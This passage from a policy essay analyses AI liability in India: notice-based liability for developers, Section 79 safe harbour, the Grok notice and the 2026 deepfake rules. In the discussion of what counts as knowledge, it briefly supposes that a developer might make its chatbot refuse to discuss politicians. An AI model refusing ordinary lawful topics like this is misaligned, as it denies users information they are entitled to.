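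The directive would help someone like the patient with the missed tumour, who cannot see the developer's data. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when one is likely but too technically complex to prove. Developers can generally still defend themselves by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which addresses part of Matthan's worry about unforeseen behaviour. The directive would not help the borrowers, because it covers injury, property damage and loss of data but not purely financial loss.

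### Who gives notice, and of which fault

Matthan writes that "we must notify" those responsible, but doesn't explain who "we" are. Victims often can't give notice. The tumour patient learned of the error eight months later and might never have learned that software was involved. A regulator could give notice if enough complaints reached it. Section 79 of the IT Act already uses notice for online content, but a complainant there can point to a particular post, whereas a chatbot may never repeat a harmful answer in the same words.

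It is also unclear who should receive the notice. If the first borrower complains to the lender and the lender never tells the developer, the developer could argue that it had no notice. The problem is worse with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, because several companies may supply parts of one agent. *Governing AI Agents*, a paper from IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI, lists liability as an unresolved issue because no settled framework divides responsibility among those companies.

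The Data Security Council of India tried to clarify this in October 2026 with a guide to how existing legal doctrines apply to agents with several vendors. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the guide is a discussion paper still open to comments. Matthan seems to want early clarity too. Mint printed his *Letter from 2035* (2025) with a subheading about the need to make agents' role legally clear "before they begin running human lives". For liability after notice to work, the law would at least have to require deployers to pass complaints on to developers.

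It is also unclear what counts as the same fault. Suppose the developer corrects the answer about early repayment, and the chatbot then misquotes the late fee. These are two faults if each wrong answer is a fault, but one if the fault is that the chatbot generates figures instead of looking them up. Developers would prefer the first definition and victims the second. The same problem arises if the error reappears in Hindi, or at another lender that uses the same model.

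The Reserve Bank committee's call for root cause analysis favours the second definition, but engineers cannot always find the cause of a model's error. Measuring how often the system fails might work better. A regulator could ask the chatbot several hundred questions about charges and treat an error rate above an agreed limit as the fault. This would suit a probabilistic technology, and nobody would need to explain why the errors occurred.

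### Reporting incidents without blame

Matthan's support for second chances is connected to his interest in how industries learn from accidents. In *Learning from Failure* he follows the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman in praising how civil aviation does this. After an Air France airliner stalled at high altitude in 2009, for example, the investigation led the whole industry to improve its speed sensors and stall recovery procedures. Suleyman co-founded the Partnership on AI, which set up a database of AI harms and near-harms. Matthan wants countries to build on this database together, so that developers and policymakers can study failures in a "non-judgemental environment".

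In his January 2025 column for Mint, he welcomed the view in the IT ministry's draft report that incident reporting should mainly reduce future harm, not find fault. The Guidelines committee later recommended a national database where organisations could report incidents confidentially and without the threat of penalties.

However, aviation is a poor argument for sparing developers liability until they have been told of a problem and failed to correct it. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, which India has joined, an airline must compensate passengers injured in accidents on international flights up to a set amount, whether or not it was careless. It owes this compensation even if investigators study the crash without assigning blame.

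An incident database could also conflict with liability after notice. If a report to the database counts as notice, companies have a reason not to report their own faults, because reporting brings them closer to liability. If it does not count, officials may know of a pattern of harm while the developer can still claim that nobody has warned it. The Guidelines committee wanted companies' complaint systems kept separate from the database. The law could keep the same separation and count only complaints and regulators' letters as notice.

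### Harms that allow no second chance

Matthan makes an exception for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because he is concerned that AI makes dangerous information easier to find and easier for people without training to understand. He writes that if any category of risk deserves "a stricter liability approach", it is this one. He does not specify whether he means strict liability or only that developers could be held liable without first getting notice and a chance to correct the problem.

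Requiring notice first clearly fails here. A developer can correct a chatbot after five complaints about loan charges, but a correction made after someone has released a pathogen does nothing for the people already killed. Even strict liability would have a limited effect, because the damages could exceed everything the developer owns. A company that a smaller disaster would already bankrupt has little extra reason to prevent a larger one. Compulsory insurance might help, as might the pre-release tests that other governments are considering.

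The evidence on how much AI adds to these risks is mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. But in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of the company's two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that are not novel.

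The two findings are compatible, because the trial measured what beginners achieved with models that are now more than a year old, while Anthropic was judging a much newer one. The newer evidence probably matters more for a rule that will govern future models, even though it comes from a developer's assessment and not a controlled trial.

Matthan limits the exception to types of weapon, but the reason for it applies more widely. The harm from a missed tumour can also be irreversible, though it affects one patient at a time. If irreversibility justifies the exception, developers' protection from liability before notice should not cover death or serious injury. It would then apply mainly to financial losses, which are the easiest harms to compensate.

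### Whether the proposal needs a new law

Two weeks after *AI Liability*, Matthan argued in *A new AI law* that existing law can deal with AI harms. The two columns are hard to reconcile. Courts can already treat an ignored complaint as evidence of carelessness, and regulators can often be lenient within their existing discretion, as envisaged in Recommendation 8. But the product liability chapter of the Consumer Protection Act has no exemption for first incidents, so Parliament would have to add one.

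Matthan could say that amending an old statute is different from passing an AI Act, and the headline of the November column did call for legislative frameworks to adapt. But the only amendment he asked for in December was on copyright. Guidance alone would not be enough. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a statement on who is responsible under English and Welsh private law when AI causes a loss, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world*. A similar statement in India could explain who is liable now, but it could not give developers an exemption that the law does not contain.

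Matthan had also recently taken a view of tort more favorable to victims. In *Homo Privaticus*, posted on *Ex Machina* on 10 October 2024, he argued that data protection law relies too heavily on consent, because people cannot negotiate privacy notices or foresee what later recipients will do with their data. He recalled proposing in his 2017 paper *Beyond Consent* that companies be held responsible for the privacy harms they cause, even if the person had consented. He now suggested that tort law could complement the liability in India's data protection statute.

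Matthan did not propose exempting a company from liability for its first privacy harm. Perhaps the difference is that a company chooses how to use personal data but does not choose each sentence its model produces. That distinction doesn't help if the lender's chatbot reveals one customer's debts to another. By Matthan's October reasoning, the company responsible for the data should pay for the harm, but by his November reasoning, the developer should be liable only if it fails to correct the problem after notice. It is unclear whether the lender should get the same exemption.

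## AI companies under the IT Act and the proposed Digital India Act

The safe harbour in Section 79 of India's IT Act already protects intermediaries until someone tells them about a problem. A chatbot company that counted as an intermediary could defeat many claims over false or harmful answers without a court examining how it built the chatbot.

### How Section 79 works

To get the immunity, a company has to meet several conditions:

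1. It must be acting as an intermediary for the record in dispute, which means handling that record for someone else.
2. The content must come from a third party.
3. The company must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify what it contains. A company that merely provides access to a communication system can qualify without meeting this condition.
4. It must observe due diligence, which includes following the government's rules for intermediaries.
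5. It must not have conspired in, abetted, aided or induced the unlawful act.
6. Once it has "actual knowledge" that someone is using the content to break the law, or the government notifies it of this, it must quickly remove the content or block access to it.

The Act does not define actual knowledge. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a platform must act on a court order or a notification from the government or its agencies, but that a private person's complaint does not give it actual knowledge. The Court thought companies such as Google and Facebook would find it very difficult to decide which of millions of requests were legitimate.

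Losing safe harbour does not make a company liable. The person suing must still prove defamation, negligence or some other wrong.

In *Transparent Take Down*, a March 2025 column, Matthan described safe harbour as protection for companies that host material "over which they have no control". He objected to the government's use of Section 79 to get posts removed, because the Act's separate blocking power, Section 69A, requires written orders and has a review committee. He saw some merit in the Sahyog portal, a central government system for takedown notices, because platforms often cannot tell whether a notice is genuine. He had seen demands, supposedly from police inspectors, sent from generic email accounts. But he expected the courts to strike the portal down unless the government added safeguards. The Karnataka High Court upheld it that September, Scroll reported, and X (formerly Twitter)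 appealed.

The column is only about users' posts. Matthan does not appear to have written one on whether safe harbour covers what an AI system produces.

### Applying the conditions to AI

Suppose a man makes a fake nude image of a colleague on his own computer and uploads it to a social network. Section 79 suits this case well, because the network stores the image for him and had no part in making it. The colleague may not need a court order, because the due diligence rules require platforms to deal with complaints about intimate or impersonating images within two hours. *Deepfakes, Due Diligence And The Good Samaritan Paradox* (Verma and Wahi, 2026) lists this limit among the changes made in February 2026. A platform that breaks the rules loses its immunity.

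A chatbot is harder to fit into the definition of an intermediary. Suppose someone asks one about a local doctor, and it falsely replies that she lost her licence for selling prescriptions. Nobody else wrote that sentence. In *Artificial Intelligence under India’s IT Rules*, Rajkotwala and Ghopesh argue that the words "that record" in the definition refer to a record that must exist independently of the service, whereas a prompt mainly triggers an answer.

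They think an AI system has a better claim to safe harbour when it responds to content already on a platform. For example, X's chatbot Grok can reply to a post when a user tags it, and Amazon's Rufus answers questions about a seller's listing. Indian courts have let intermediaries do quite a lot with other people's records. In *Amazon v. Amway*, for instance, the Delhi High Court accepted that a company could warehouse and deliver sellers' goods and still be an intermediary. On this reading, the same model could have safe harbour when it explains a post but not when it answers in its own window. But if it invented an accusation under the post, the platform would look more like a publisher.

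Now suppose the social network offers its own image generator, and the man uses it to undress his colleague in an ordinary photo. The network still hosts the post, but it also made the picture. If intermediary status depends on what a company does with each record, safe harbour might cover the hosting and not the generation. The colleague could also argue that the network "aided" the man. Mondaq's *The crumbling shield of safe harbor* lists "aided" among several undefined terms in Section 79. Anand, Mishra and Dubey write in *From Neutral Conduits to Content Architects* that safe harbour suited passive hosting and was not designed with platforms running their own AI in mind.

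The *India AI Governance Guidelines* take a similar view. They say the immunity would seem not to cover many AI systems that generate or modify content. They note that the definition of an intermediary is broad enough to include cyber cafes, and recommend amending the Act to clarify how the law classifies AI systems, what obligations each developer, deployer or user has, and how liability falls on them. They leave open what should happen to developers and deployers who neglect due diligence. Matthan shares this position as a member of the committee that wrote the guidelines, but he has not set it out in a column of his own.

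The government has been less definite. In July 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether chatbots are intermediaries, and whether the government would distinguish systems that pass on other people's content from systems that generate their own. The junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that the answer depends on the nature of the service and its functions, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). That is a fair reading of the Act, but it gives a chatbot company little idea of whether it counts as an intermediary.

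### Whether the output is the company's own speech

*Unpacking MeitY’s Proposed IT Rules Amendments* (Agrawal, 2025) sets out the arguments for and against protecting generative tools. The argument for protection is mainly that a developer chooses the training data and architecture, but users' prompts then influence how the model evolves, so the developer has much less control than a newspaper has over its articles. The claim about prompts is weak for most chatbots, because their parameters do not change while people use them. The company decides when to update the model and whether to train it on users' conversations.

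In a better version of the argument, the user is the author. If someone asks for a fake video of a politician taking a bribe, the idea is theirs, and the tool resembles a photo editor. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh find some support for this in the February 2026 rules, which refer to tools that may "enable, permit, or facilitate" the creation of synthetic content. But this argument does not fit the case of the person who asked about the doctor, because that person did not ask for a lie.

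Agrawal's main authority on the other side is *Google LLC v. DRS Logistics*, in which the Delhi High Court refused to treat Google as a mere conduit for adverts that its software selected and placed. If a company can lose the immunity by choosing among other people's adverts, it is hard to see why a company whose software writes something new should keep it.

The German court that held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 took the same side. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, quote the court as calling the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", and they agree. They think an AI summary is closer to a newspaper, which chooses its words and is liable for them, than to a phone company, which carries whatever its callers say, because the summary rewrites its sources.

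Schneier and Sanders cite tests that found mistakes in about 10 per cent of Google's summaries. They calculate that, with more than 5 trillion searches a year, Google produces 16,000 faulty summaries every second. The true figure must be lower, because not every search produces a summary, but it is still large enough to make liability expensive. They accept that companies may be unable to run AI lawyers and doctors at a profit if they are liable for what those systems do. Matthan's argument that AI is a necessity for India is an objection to their position, at least in places without a doctor.

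The ruling does not bind Indian courts. It also concerned a company that displayed its own model's answers on its own search page. A developer that rented its model to a bank could argue that the answers were the bank's speech.

### Safe harbour compared with liability after notice

Safe harbour is similar to Matthan's proposal for liability after notice, though his columns do not compare the two. Under both, a company that learns of a problem can avoid liability by dealing with it. The case for waiting until the company has notice is stronger with safe harbour, because the host did not write the post and its main fault would be to leave it up. An AI developer, however, made the system that produced the harmful answer, even if it did not foresee that answer.

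Matthan could reply that developers do not control each answer either. But developers can test a system before they release it, which a social network cannot do with its users.

The two also need different rules about what counts as knowledge. If the *Shreya Singhal* standard applied to the lender's chatbot that misquoted a repayment charge, the borrowers would need a court order or a government notice to make the developer correct the error. The Supreme Court had good reason to require this for posts, because a platform that feared liability over every complaint would remove lawful speech. A false loan charge has no comparable value as speech, so an ordinary complaint could reasonably count as notice. Answers about politicians are a harder case, because a developer might respond to complaints by making the chatbot refuse to discuss politicians.

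Matthan's experience with takedown demands also suggests that his proposal would need a way to authenticate official notices. If platforms cannot tell whether a notice came from the police, developers would have the same trouble.

### Tracing blame through the consent system

Even if AI companies had no safe harbour, a court would still have to work out which of them was at fault. To help with this, the IT ministry's draft report of January 2025 suggested that the government give everyone in the AI ecosystem a permanent, unique identity and use its consent artefact to record what each of them did. The artefact is a standard electronic record of a person's permission to share data. Businesses called consent managers handle these permissions and transfer the data.

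In his January 2025 column for Mint, Matthan wrote that the idea "makes my skin crawl". He argued that using the system to identify and track participants would go against privacy by design, the principle on which the government had built it. He also argued that the idea would not work, because consent managers cannot see the content that passes through them and have no way to establish permanent, unique identities.

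Suppose a borrower lets her bank send six months of statements to a lender, whose model then wrongly refuses her a loan. The consent record can show that she agreed to share the statements and for what purpose, but not whether the model misread them, because the consent manager saw neither the statements nor the decision. The lender's own logs would be far more useful for checking that.

Matthan objects to using this tool for a job it cannot do. He is not against building rules into technology, and says in the same column that he "literally wrote the book on it". His objection may become relevant again because, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026), the government's delayed consultation paper is supposed to be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework for AI.

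### The Digital India Act

The government once planned to replace the IT Act with a Digital India Act. *Digital India Act* (Avasarala and Phillips, 2023) describes the outline of the law that the junior IT minister presented on 9 March 2023. The IT Act treats intermediaries alike, but the new law would have put social networks, search engines, online marketplaces, gaming platforms and internet providers in different classes with different rules.

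The minister also questioned whether every intermediary should have safe harbour. Avasarala and Phillips thought the government might limit it to companies such as internet, telecom and hosting providers, which would have left it unclear whether social networks and search engines still qualified. For high-risk AI systems, the outline included quality testing, algorithmic accountability and assessments of threats and vulnerabilities.

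After the 2024 election, the government confirmed that it still intended to pass the Digital India Act. By then it had held two consultations, according to Index on Censorship's *Looking forward challenges facing online speech regulation in India* (2024). As of December 2026, the new Act is not law, the IT Act remains in force, and the ministry is working on a separate AI law instead.

Matthan does not appear to have written a column about the proposed Digital India Act. The proposal's division of companies by function resembles what the Guidelines committee later recommended. Its duties for high-risk AI look more like those in the European draft that he criticised in 2023, though the outline was too brief to show how strict they would have been.

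### The Grok notice

Without a Digital India Act, the ministry has had to use the IT Act. On 2 January 2026 it sent X a notice after users flooded the platform with explicit images that Grok had made of people without their consent. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok’s images*, the ministry accused X of neglecting due diligence, demanded a report on its corrective action and threatened it with the loss of Section 79 immunity. X acknowledged its mistake, removed content and suspended accounts. The ministry called X's reply inadequate and asked how Grok's architecture, data and filters prevented such images.

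This looks a lot like Matthan's proposal in practice, because the harm was repeated, the ministry gave notice, and X had a chance to correct the fault. But the ministry was threatening to remove an immunity that X might never have had for pictures its own system made, if the Guidelines committee's reading two months earlier was right. Removing the immunity would not have compensated the victims, who would each still have had to sue. The questions about prevention also go further than Matthan's rule, which covers only correction.

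The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, argued that the ministry has no power under the Act to issue general compliance directions. It wanted legislation on how companies design these products, including compulsory red teaming. It also wanted regulators to be able to order "algorithmic disgorgement", a severe form of model-level regulation that generally means making a company delete a model.

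### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

The ministry had proposed the February 2026 rules on deepfakes before the Grok notice, in October 2025. They cover AI-made or AI-altered audio, images and video that look or sound real. Companies that offer tools for making such content must use reasonable technical measures to block four kinds of it:

- child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent
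- false documents and electronic records
- content connected with preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition
- deceptive depictions of real people or events

Lawful synthetic content must carry a visible label and metadata identifying the platform that produced it. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether they used AI and check the answer. All platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to obey a court order or government notice to remove content. The definition of synthetic content does not cover text, so these duties would not help the doctor whom the chatbot defamed.

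Verma and Wahi, lawyers at Kochhar & Co., welcome a provision that lets platforms remove content under the rules without losing safe harbour. They write that a lawyer might previously have warned a platform that scanning for deepfakes would look like editing. When the provision was still a draft, Agrawal doubted that the government could promise this protection in rules. A platform that checks content may gain the knowledge that ends its immunity under the Act, and rules cannot override an Act.

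Rajkotwala and Ghopesh raise a more basic problem of the same kind. The rules impose duties on "intermediaries" that offer AI tools, but the ministry cannot use rules to widen the Act's definition of an intermediary. They expect neither side to mention this in a dispute between the government and a platform, because the government would undermine its own rules and the platform would risk its safe harbour. A victim suing the platform, such as the colleague in the altered photo, would have every reason to mention it, so the courts may first decide in a private suit whether image generators are intermediaries.

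Matthan does not appear to have published a view on the Grok notice or these rules, so this comparison relies on his other columns. The rules fit his preference for regulating uses because they mostly target deception and other specific harms rather than AI models in general. They fit badly with his view that the law should specify results and leave the method open, because they prescribe labels, metadata and deadlines in hours. Companies must also block the four kinds of content before anyone reports a fault. This is easy to defend for intimate images, because nobody can reliably remove a picture once it has spread.

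### Later proposals and the review of safe harbour

On 30 March 2026 the ministry published further draft amendments. One would make safe harbour depend on following the ministry's advisories, standard operating procedures, codes of practice and similar documents. Another would require platforms to keep user data for at least 180 days. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and civil society groups, objected in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* that such documents have no independent legal authority and that the ministry can issue them without Parliament. It feared that platforms would remove lawful posts to be safe.

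The draft conflicts with *Transparent Take Down*, where Matthan wanted takedown demands to follow procedures that the Supreme Court had approved. It would also put AI companies in the odd position of having to follow every advisory to keep an immunity they may not have.

By July 2026 the government was reviewing whether AI companies should have safe harbour at all. Outlook Business, drawing on reports in two other newspapers, said the government was looking for gaps in the IT Act and the existing guidelines as part of its work on an AI law. Officials were considering liability for companies that develop advanced models, as well as the risks of AI agents. SFLC.in (2026), a digital rights organisation, says the ministry was reported in November to be reconsidering safe harbour for intermediaries more generally. Weakening that protection would be a much bigger change, since a network that merely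 hosted the man's fake image could be held liable, as well as one whose tool had made it.

The narrower review follows from the Guidelines committee's request for clarity. But if Parliament only declared that generative AI falls outside Section 79, developers would face ordinary negligence and product liability law. To adopt Matthan's proposal, Parliament would have to write a second conditional immunity covering what a company's own system produces. The measures of 2026 mostly move away from immunity, towards more duties for companies that offer generative tools.
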